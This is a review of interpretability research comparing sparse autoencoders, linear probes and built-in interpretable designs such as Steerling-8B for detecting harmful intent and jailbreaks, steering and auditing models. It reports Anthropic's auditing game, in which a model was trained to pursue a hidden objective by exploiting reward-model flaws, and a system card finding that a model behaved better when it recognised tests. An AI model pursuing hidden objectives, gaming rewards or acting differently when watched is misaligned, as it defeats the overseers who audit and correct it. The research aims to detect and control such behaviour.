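An explanation that is only partly faithful can still be useful if it helps someone do a task better than they could without it. Safety researchers have tried decompositions on three tasks: detecting a property such as harmful intent, steering a model's behaviour, and auditing a model for problems nobody has pointed out. Each task also has a simpler method that needs neither a dictionary nor a special architecture, and a result means little unless it is compared with that method. Nearly all the evidence on the built-in route comes from Guide Labs' own tests of Steerling-8B. Weight-sparse models are still small and handle only Python, so they can't yet be tested on these tasks.

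### Detecting harmful intent

The simple baseline for detecting a property is a linear probe. Researchers collect a model's activations on examples labelled for that property and fit a single direction *w*, so that the dot product *w* · *x* with an activation *x* is higher when the property is present.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with SAE features on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even if the model refused to help. The team trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different datasets. Some harmful test prompts included kinds of jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training set. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as synonyms for its key words.

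The linear probe did better than the SAEs on these unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the reverse, because a linear probe can use any pattern in thousands of numbers, including accidental ones, so a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer ways to go wrong. The probe's AUC on the unfamiliar prompts was 0.999, which means it almost never scored a harmless prompt above a harmful one. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kinds, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

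Part of the problem was information missing from the dictionary. A probe that reads the SAE's reconstruction computes *w* · *x̂*, so it loses *w* · (*x* − *x̂*), the residual's contribution. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, losing that term lowered performance by 0.002 on familiar kinds of test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The larger drop matters for a safety monitor, which has to cope with new kinds of attack.

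SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version, one of the best features for spotting harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before running the comparison, which probably made the linear probe more reliable too, so the final scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which SAEs might help, such as few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test text unlike the training text. On average, SAE probes did worse in every condition than logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the pool's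 performance.

Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results tended to favour SAEs until the team found a stronger baseline. For example, linear probes, like SAEs, could reveal flaws in a dataset if researchers looked at the text the probes scored highest. An Anthropic study of biology-related misuse had found that SAEs did slightly better when the classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues point out that Kantamneni's team found this approach didn't systematically beat a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

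Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that these experiments are a poor test of SAE quality. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help, because there is no strong reason to expect a classifier that uses only a few concepts to generalise better. He sees more promise in cases where nobody can collect examples that isolate the property of interest. For example, if a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies relies partly on gender, researchers who recognise the gender features can switch them off without labelled data on gender. Marks knows of only one other technique that works under these conditions, the concept bottleneck. But a simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also did well.

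A member of the DeepMind team replied that safety researchers care about harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs, whether the dictionary missed the concept or the model has no such concept. This seems the more important point for someone choosing a monitor. If labelled examples are available, a linear probe is more accurate and takes less compute.

Steerling's concept detector reaches an AUC of 96.2% on known concepts, but that figure comes from ordinary passages rather than jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that the built-in route would do better. The detector is also much like a supervised probe, so the fair baseline would be a linear probe trained with the same labels on an ordinary model's activations. If the Atlas library has no concept for the property someone wants to detect, they would still have to search the unnamed concepts or train a probe.

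### Steering with SAE features

The simple way to steer a model is to tell it what to do. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting with SAE features and other methods. Each test combines an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", with a concept the answer should include, such as baseball. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

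3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. An answer with a zero on any rating scores zero overall, so a method can't do well by filling the text with baseball words and ignoring the instruction.

Prompting was much more effective than SAE steering, and other simple baselines beat SAEs too. This may be partly because of how the test chose and used the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note that AxBench relied on existing labels written by language models and used the same steering strength for every feature. They looked for better labels in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature. They discarded features that seemed to have little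 effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the strength for each one.

With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that AxBench uses as a reference, but still didn't match prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That is true, but a developer who wants to steer such a model can use the same advantage. Their method also needs labelled data, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't. Because they chose the best 50 matches, their results show what good features can do but not how often a user would find one for a particular concept.

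Labelled examples also allow a simpler way to steer. Researchers can average a model's activations on text with a property and on text without it, then use the difference as the steering direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of whether this method could make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. It scored 84.5 with raw activations and 42.3 with SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

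### Steering with built-in concepts

In February 2026, Guide Labs published its first test of steering in Steerling-8B, which covered 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 out of 2 and lowered text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The test didn't include a prompting baseline, so it doesn't show whether steering works better than asking for the concept in a prompt.

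The later technical report does include prompting. Guide Labs chose 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed opening for 128 tokens. For the prompting baseline, it put the concept's name and description before that opening. A Mistral model, following Guide Labs' instructions, rated the text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality. The table shows the results before and after mid-training, and those from a short trial of training the model to respond to steering.

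| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short trial without steering phases, steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short trial with steering phases, steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

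Before mid-training, steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the steered text was much worse, so prompting scored better overall. The prompting baseline was fairly weak because the pretrained model hadn't learned to follow instructions. Steering also failed completely for roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones.

The steering phases appear to have helped in the trial. They raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189, mainly by improving the quality of the text. The version without them still scored higher than the pretrained model, so some of the full version's gain over the pretrained model probably came from ordinary training on better data.

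The final model scored lower than the trial version, possibly because it had far more ordinary training after its steering phases or because it was trained on a different mix of text. Its score of 1.148 is also slightly below the pretrained model's score with prompting. Guide Labs gives no prompting score for the final model, and mid-training could have improved its response to prompts too, so the table doesn't show that steering works better than prompting in the final model.

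These scores for Steerling are not directly comparable with those for SAEs, although Guide Labs says it followed AxBench's protocol. Its version uses a different judge and different concepts, and it leaves out the rating for following instructions. It also averages in a different order. AxBench calculates a harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results, whereas the table's harmonic means come from the average concept and quality scores. If half of a model's answers score 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half score the reverse, both averages are 1, so the table's method gives 1 while AxBench's gives 0. When Guide Labs calculates the score answer by answer, the final model gets 0.963 instead of 1.148.

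### Auditing for a hidden objective

Detection and steering require someone to choose the property in advance. An audit is harder because the problem may be something nobody has thought to look for. In a 2025 auditing game, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

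Three of the teams found it, using SAE features, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. This shows the value of access, but the successful teams could examine both the model's internals and its training data, so the result alone doesn't show how much the features contributed.

The simple baseline here is semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning. Marks, who worked on the game, later wrote that semantic search was a good baseline and that this result should lower expectations for interpretability in general, not only for SAEs. However, the game may have favoured search because the training data included documents that described the supposed flaws. If a model developed a harmful objective without such documents, there might be no obvious text to find.

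### Features in system cards

Anthropic has also used SAE features to investigate models before release, and reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 examines whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. The first evidence was that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers then looked for features that had become more active on test scenarios over the course of training, and found some related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

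The transcripts showed that the model sometimes mentioned being in a test, but they couldn't show whether recognising the test affected its behaviour. Intervening inside the model gave evidence that it did. The researchers may not have needed an SAE for this, because they also suppressed directions they had found by comparing pairs of prompts.

The features seem to have added less in a case from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer and then, after agitated reasoning, gave another. Researchers found that features associated with emotions such as panic were active in these episodes. The written reasoning already looked distressed, so the features mainly supported an impression readers could get from the text.

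### Guide Labs' demonstration

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (March 2026) describes a two-stage process for auditing and controlling a model. The user first looks up the concepts that contributed to a harmful output, such as instructions for making smoke bombs, and retrieves similar passages from the 1.35 trillion tokens of training text. The user then suppresses those concepts or replaces the model's concept activations with those of a refusal such as "I cannot help with that".

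The auditing stage is much easier than Anthropic's game because the outputs are openly harmful, so the auditor doesn't have to discover that there is a problem. Retrieving similar training text is also a form of semantic search, the baseline that did well in the game. Anyone with access to an ordinary model's training data could do much the same without a concept module. Only the concept list is specific to Steerling, and Guide Labs doesn't test whether it helps people find problems faster or find ones they would otherwise miss.

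The evidence for control is stronger because it includes a measured result. Concept control reduced the share of prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset, that led Steerling to produce harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs says this was a bigger improvement than it got by fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 corrective examples. But that was a different model with different training, so the comparison can't show whether concept control or fine-tuning would work better on Steerling. There is also no prompting baseline, such as an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

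Replacing the activations with those of a refusal on every prompt would make the model refuse harmless requests too. To avoid this, a developer would first need a separate way to detect harmful prompts, and a linear probe might be the best tool for that. Guide Labs does not report how often the model refuses harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the method blocks harmful answers without also blocking harmless ones. With the intervention, nearly three in ten prompts still produced harmful answers.

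### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests both routes with the same data, model size and task. The SAE results for harmful intent come from a Gemma chat model that generates text one token at a time, while the Steerling results come from a diffusion model and use different concepts and a different judge. Any of these differences could explain a gap between their scores.

A fair comparison would need an ordinary counterpart to Steerling, which the capability studies also lacked. Researchers would fit SAEs and transcoders to the counterpart, then give both models the same harmful prompts, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, with a linear probe on each model as the baseline. For steering, they would use the same concepts and judge for both models, tune the steering strength with equal care, and also test prompting. For auditing, they would train the same hidden objective into both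 models and give separate teams equal time to find it. Some teams would have only semantic search, to measure how much the concepts or features helped.

A simpler test could use Steerling alone. Researchers could fit an SAE to its final vector, which the concept module also takes as input, and compare the SAE's features with the named concepts on detection and steering. This would hold the model and the data fixed, but it would probably favour the named concepts because Steerling's training has already shaped that vector to suit them.

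## Which route have safety researchers favoured since 2023, and why?

Since 2023, the largest interpretability teams have mostly studied models after training. Anthropic, which did much to popularise SAEs, first tried to build models that would be easier to interpret, and has explained why it stopped.

### Three strategies in 2022

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* describes three ways to deal with superposition. The first is to train models without it. The second is to find a model's feature directions after training, without changing the model. The third combines the two by reducing superposition during training and then decoding what remains.

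The aim in each case was a complete list of the model's features. Researchers might be able to use such a list to show, for example, that features related to deception do not affect a model's responses to users.

The team expected that preventing superposition would greatly reduce capability. A penalty on neuron activity removed it from their toy networks but raised the loss. Language models know about many things that come up less than once in a million tokens, and a model would need far more neurons to give each of them its own. But this assumes that the number of neurons is the constraint. If a model used compute only for the neurons active on a given token, dedicated neurons might take no more compute than shared ones, which is why the team was interested in mixture-of-experts models.

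Decoding a model after training doesn't affect its capability, but researchers don't know how many features to look for and have to work with however much superposition (overlap between features) training has produced. One argument for the combined strategy was that if training has settled on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, a slightly smaller amount should give almost the same loss. Developers could then make a model a little easier to decode while barely reducing its capability.

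### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had already tried to reduce superposition in real language models. In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), changed the function that each MLP applies to its neurons. The new function, SoLU, is

SoLU(*x*) = *x* · softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Strongly active neurons therefore suppress weaker ones. If a feature activates a single neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU leaves it almost unchanged. If a feature is spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), each value shrinks to ¼. This encourages the model to represent a feature with one neuron during training.

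SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The team then added LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations, after SoLU. With this change, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

Members of the team tested whether SoLU neurons were easier to interpret by spending a minute or two on each of 600 neurons, without knowing which came from SoLU models. They looked for a single rule that explained at least 80% of a neuron's strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary neurons. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. The team didn't know why the gain shrank, but suggested that larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognise.

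The rescaling that restored the models' performance may also have hidden some of their features. LayerNorm gives the same output for a vector and for a copy a quarter of its size, so it can restore features that SoLU has suppressed. One researcher checked this by sorting about a thousand pieces of text that activated a neuron for the words "left" and "right". After the rescaling, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, but Elhage and colleagues still warned that someone who looked only at the readable neurons could wrongly believe they had seen all the features.

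SoLU's developers still considered it an improvement. But in a note added later, they said they had become more pessimistic about their test of the neurons, because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does when weakly active.

Steerling's residual raises a similar concern four years later. In both designs, the model is more capable when some information can bypass the parts people can read.

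### Why Anthropic turned to dictionary learning

By October 2023, Anthropic had given up on preventing superposition through architecture. Bricken and colleagues had expected models without superposition to be possible but much less capable. After spending "a significant amount of time" on the approach, they concluded that it had a more basic problem.

Their main evidence was that some neurons stayed polysemantic even in models that could activate only one neuron at a time and so could not use superposition. This may be because responding to two features can give a lower loss than responding to one, as in the calculation in the first section.

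This result depends on language models' use of cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Suppose training instead minimised the squared error of the predicted probabilities. If the neuron responds to one feature, the error is zero a quarter of the time and ⅔ otherwise, for an average of ½. If it responds to two features, the error is always ½. The average error is the same, so training would not favour the polysemantic neuron. SAEs learn by minimising squared error, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues expected them to avoid the problem.

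They also chose SAEs over more powerful methods of finding sparse directions because those methods might find features that are present in the activations but that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is built much like the model's MLP layers, so it should be about as good as they are at separating features. SAEs could also be trained on billions of activations, and the team found that more training data made the features easier to interpret.

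The argument against architecture is narrower than the conclusion that Bricken and colleagues drew from it. Their example has four features and one neuron. With four neurons, each could respond to one feature and the loss would be zero. The problem therefore depends on the model having more features than neurons, which is probably true of any practical language model. Still, this suggests that wider models could do better, as do the later results on chess models and weight-sparse transformers. The argument also doesn't cover models trained on named concepts, because their extra loss trains each unit to represent a specified concept. Bricken and colleagues gave a good reason to doubt that sparse activations alone would make every neuron readable, but they didn't show that no architecture could help.

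### The years of sparse autoencoders

Within a year, all three leading laboratories were training SAEs on large models. Anthropic published features from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and noted on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that some appeared to be safety-relevant. OpenAI trained an SAE on GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in an update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study how SAEs work. The team later released the original Gemma Scope.

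These priorities and releases are better evidence of what researchers favoured than a paper count, because each available survey covers only one route. Lamsiyah and colleagues, for example, review only SAE studies.

In March 2025, Anthropic moved from listing features to tracing how they interact, using cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The next month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody can stop AI progress but people can still influence the order in which developers build things. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes his goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. It also reports that Anthropic took part in a $50 million investment in Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

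Amodei's goal doesn't rule out built-in designs, since a developer could also look for problems in a model with a concept module. But SAEs and transcoders, the methods Anthropic had been scaling up, work on finished models.

### Leaving SAEs, but not finished models

A Google DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority in the same month that Anthropic published its circuit-tracing work. Smith and colleagues announced the change after SAEs did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent.

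Smith and colleagues said this result would not have been enough on its own, but other teams had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at making them forget information. Any one of these tasks might have suited SAEs badly. But Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they beat the alternatives. They had similar doubts about transcoders, and suggested that the field was somewhat "over invested" in SAEs.

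Google DeepMind's researchers still expected SAEs to help investigate puzzling behaviour, and recommended that future work study the causes of known flaws instead of trying to improve reconstruction scores. The company continued to support researchers who use SAEs after its change of priorities, releasing Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

The team instead planned projects that start with a finished model: comparing models before and after fine-tuning, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

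Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the new approach more fully around the start of December 2025. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, it would choose tasks with measurable results and try the simplest method first. It said it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs but learned little in the first six months about whether they could make activations interpretable in general. Researchers had improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

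The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Subtracting a direction associated with that recognition raised the model's rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from a sparse autoencoder.

Nanda (2025) used the same example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, called himself "a big convert to probes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Probes and steering directions both work on ordinary models, so researchers who switch from SAEs to them are still taking the post-hoc route.

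The team also rejected designs with built-in interpretability for frontier models. It acknowledged "some progress on inherently interpretable models", but saw no signs that they would become cheap enough. This was about three months before Guide Labs announced Steerling-8B, so the team may have had in mind designs that lose much more capability than Steerling-8B does.

### Built-in designs return

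The main releases since 2024 show how little of the leading laboratories' work has gone into built-in designs.

| Date | Organisation | Release | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic | SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet | Post-hoc |
| 2024 | OpenAI | SAE for GPT-4 | Post-hoc |
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope | Post-hoc |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Post-hoc |
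| Late 2025 | OpenAI | Weight-sparse transformers | Built-in |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope 2 | Post-hoc |
| February 2026 | Guide Labs | Steerling-8B | Built-in |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | SAE features in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card | Post-hoc |

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are the clearest exception among the leading laboratories. The team wants small, readable models that could help explain ordinary ones, and doesn't propose to replace its frontier models with them. Anthropic's researchers suggested a similar use in 2022, arguing that even a weak model without superposition would be valuable because its features would be known.

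Guide Labs makes a more ambitious claim, presenting Steerling-8B as evidence that developers can build interpretability into useful models without losing much capability. But it is a small company whose main business depends on this route, so the release doesn't show that researchers elsewhere have changed their minds.

Anthropic's 2026 system card suggests that the company still uses SAEs, at least to investigate strange behaviour before a release. In February 2026, a researcher in its Fellows Program replicated OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models. This shows some interest in interpretable-by-design models, but one replication on small models is a much smaller commitment than Anthropic has made to SAEs and transcoders.

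### The case against explaining finished models

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument against post-hoc explanations. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* is mainly about systems that affect people's lives, such as those courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

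Rudin argued that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a black-box model. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a person affected by one decision may not know whether the explanation is wrong in their case. She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data consists of meaningful variables such as age and number of previous offences. In one of her examples, a few simple rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some US courts use.

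Her point about faithfulness applies well to transcoders, since replacement models built from them often predict a different next token than the original model does. Her point about accuracy is harder to apply to language models. Nobody has a short list of rules that can write an essay or fix a program, so developers can't simply choose an interpretable model that performs equally well.

Julius Adebayo, the chief executive of Guide Labs, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary training rewards a model for correct predictions but doesn't constrain how it organises information. He says the model may represent one concept in several ways, and researchers can't determine which of them matters by applying a tool afterwards. He compares using such tools to "reading tea leaves". He updated the essay in March 2026 to include Steerling.

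One of Adebayo's examples is a transformer trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. It gave almost perfect directions, but its internal map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. He also describes an experiment in which researchers randomised the last layer of an image-recognition model, then applied 15 methods meant to show which parts of a picture the model relied on. The methods still produced plausible explanations. Adebayo concludes that a method isn't explaining a model if it doesn't distinguish a trained model from a broken one.

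He says SAEs have the same problem, citing their dependence on the random seed and the comparisons with partly random SAEs. The seed results support him, but he overstates the comparisons when he writes that random SAEs "match" trained ones, because only the partly random SAEs came close.

He says probes face this limit too. A probe doesn't show how a model reaches its answer, but someone who needs only an accurate monitor, as in Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts, may not need to know.

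The taxi example is also a problem for Guide Labs' approach. Steerling's concept module takes only the transformer's final vector as input, so the model could have an incoherent map of Manhattan and still activate the right concepts for "streets" and "taxis". The concept loss may improve how the model organises its internal representations, but nobody has shown that it does so throughout the model.

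Adebayo partly agrees with Smith and colleagues at DeepMind about what is wrong, as both doubt that ordinary models contain a single set of "true concepts" for an SAE to find. Adebayo concludes that developers should impose a structure during training, while the DeepMind team concludes that researchers should accept partial understanding and judge tools by what they can do. Which response is better depends partly on whether an imposed structure describes the model's reasoning or only its final output.

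### How good are the reasons for the post-hoc preference?

The most convincing reason for favouring post-hoc methods is that researchers need to examine the models people use. Anthropic can't find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently during tests by studying Steerling. This matters more if dangerous systems may arrive soon, and Google DeepMind says it particularly values work that would produce benefits within two to five years. But developers keep training new models, and the need to study current ones doesn't explain why they couldn't design the next ones to be interpretable.

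Cost explains more of the reluctance to do that. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that asking companies to spend millions of dollars more for the same performance would be "a tough sell", even if interpretability improved dramatically. This argument is strong against weight-sparse training but weaker against designs with a small tax. Anthropic abandoned the architectural approach even though SoLU with LayerNorm had almost no measurable effect on performance, so cost can't have been its only reason. If outside researchers confirmed that Steerling's tax is small, developers would have less reason to reject a concept module because of cost, though they would still need evidence that it helps.

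Post-hoc tools are also much easier to experiment with. A university researcher can download Gemma and its dictionaries and test an idea without pretraining anything, whereas testing a change to Steerling's architecture at full size would require another pretraining run. Even a laboratory that can afford such runs could try far more versions of an SAE than of the architecture. This probably helped the post-hoc literature grow faster, but it is not evidence that either route gives more faithful explanations.

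The failure of early built-in designs now seems the weakest reason for favouring post-hoc methods. SoLU and the models with one active neuron both tried to make neurons readable by limiting their activity. Newer designs limit the weights or train on named concepts, and they have different main problems, such as heavy compute requirements and concept leakage. SAEs have had serious failures too, and researchers responded by developing transcoders, new sparsity rules and better tests. Built-in designs for language models have received much less of this work, so their early failures are limited evidence about what they could achieve with similar effort.

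## Can the two routes be combined?

Researchers have tried three ways to get some of the benefits of a built-in decomposition without pretraining a large interpretable model. They train an interpretable model to mirror an ordinary one, fine-tune an ordinary model to make it easier to interpret, or split a trained model's weights into simpler parts. For each, the main question is whether the explanation describes the model people use or a substitute for it.

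### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI doubt that weight-sparse transformers will ever reach frontier capability, so they also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They train the sparse model together with bridges, one before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose features are the coordinates of the sparse model's residual stream. The sparse model also computes each layer's features from the previous layer's through few enough connections to trace, which ordinary SAEs don't do.

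Training adds three losses to the usual next-token loss. One penalises translation errors in both directions. The other two use hybrid runs, in which one model computes the early layers, a bridge translates the result, and the other model finishes. One of these losses is for switches from dense to sparse and the other is for the reverse, and both penalise differences between the hybrid's predictions and the dense model's. The hybrid runs matter because even a small translation error can change the predictions a lot if it falls along a direction that later layers depend on. Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense blocks would give the same predictions. But a four-layer model has eight blocks and so 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so training uses only those that switch once.

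Researchers can make an edit in the sparse model and carry it over to the dense one. Suppose a sparse channel is +1 for a double-quoted string and −1 for a single-quoted one. Switching from double to single changes the channel by −2. Researchers multiply −2 by the channel's row in the decoder, correct for the different scales of the two models, and add the resulting vector to the dense model's activations.

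Gao and colleagues demonstrated this on a dense model and a sparse model, each with four layers. In one test, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and moving the sparse model's quote-type channel to its single-quote value steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote. The other test used code in which a colon follows "while True" and a new line follows "return True". One sparse channel was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which all end in a colon. On a prompt ending in "return True", moving this channel towards its "while True" value made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. They describe this result as consistent with a partial edit. The dense model may also represent the type of line in directions that the channel doesn't capture.

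These results suggest that the sparse channels correspond to directions the dense model uses, but they don't show that the dense model computes the quote type in the same way as the sparse circuit. Bridges test the match more closely than a comparison of final outputs would, because the two models have to agree before every block. But as with transcoders, matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms, and researchers still have to find the circuit by pruning, with the risks described earlier. The circuit therefore explains the sparse model, with some evidence connecting that explanation to the dense model.

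Gao and colleagues propose limiting the compute needed for a frontier model by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think this could support safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. But researchers would first have to collect text on which the large model deceives or refuses. A new form of deception might fall outside that set, where the two models haven't been trained to agree. Researchers might at least be able to tell from unusually large translation errors that the sparse model no longer applies.

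### Fine-tuning a model around a dictionary

Developers can insert a sparse layer into a pretrained model and fine-tune the model to work with it, instead of training a second model. Tamkin and colleagues did this with codebooks in 2023. Chen, Engels and Tegmark applied the idea to SAEs in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They froze the SAE and the model's original weights, and trained small adapters to make the model's predictions with the SAE inserted match its predictions without it. Karvonen did the reverse, fine-tuning the SAE to suit the model.

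With SAEs from the original Gemma Scope, fine-tuning on 15 million tokens removed 30–55% of the increase in loss. The method worked on models with up to 27 billion parameters and removed a larger share in larger models. The remaining increase was between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. If the original loss is about 2.5, an increase of 0.17 is equivalent to roughly a threefold loss of training compute under the conversion used earlier, and an increase of 0.01 is equivalent to almost no loss.

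Much of this improvement seems to come from fairly simple corrections. Chen and colleagues got much of the benefit by adapting only the layer after the SAE. Karvonen found that a very small adapter on the SAE itself gave more than half the gain from fine-tuning all the SAE's weights.

The effect of fine-tuning depends on where the adapters go. With JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapt only the layers after the SAE. The earlier layers and the SAE stay the same, so a feature is active on the same tokens as in the original model, and its label remains as accurate as before. But the later layers may now use the feature differently, so an intervention on the adapted model doesn't show what the feature does in the original. With TopK SAEs, the team can adapt every layer, so the SAE's input activations can change too.

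One SAE makes only one point in the model readable. When Chen and colleagues inserted seven SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. With three SAEs, it reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, which is lower than the loss with a single SAE and no fine-tuning. A developer could deploy such a model without restoring the residuals, but the layers between the SAEs would still be dense.

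Retrofits that add concepts to a pretrained model seem narrower so far. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) starts with a pretrained model that reads clinical notes, extracts concepts from it with an SAE, and uses those concepts to guide its fine-tuning. The resulting model is closer to the classifiers that Koh and colleagues designed concept bottlenecks for than to a general model like Steerling.

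### Making attention sparse after pretraining

Fine-tuning can also simplify the connections between tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to every attention connection between token positions. Each gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open depends on how well the query matches the key. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas standard attention always lets a little information through.

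Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the prediction loss. It gives more weight to closing gates when the loss is below the limit and more weight to prediction when the loss is above it. An extra loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model.

| Model | Original loss | Loss limit | Connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
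| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their limits. Draye and colleagues describe this as preserving the original performance, which slightly overstates the result. By the earlier conversion, the increases correspond to about 1.1 and 1.3 times the compute. This penalty is still tiny compared with that of weight-sparse training, though this method leaves the MLPs dense.

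The remaining attention is much easier to trace. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 attention heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only 9 for the sparse version. Across their tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

They then combined the two routes by training cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the attribution graph connects features for "large" to the answer "small". More than 40 heads carry most of that connection in the original model, compared with five in the sparse one. With so few heads, the team could also trace why those heads attend to "large". Features for "opposite" and "large" shape the keys, and features for bracketed words shape the queries. Ordinary attribution graphs don't show this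 because they freeze attention. The team didn't repeat this on OLMo because training the transcoders would have taken too much compute.

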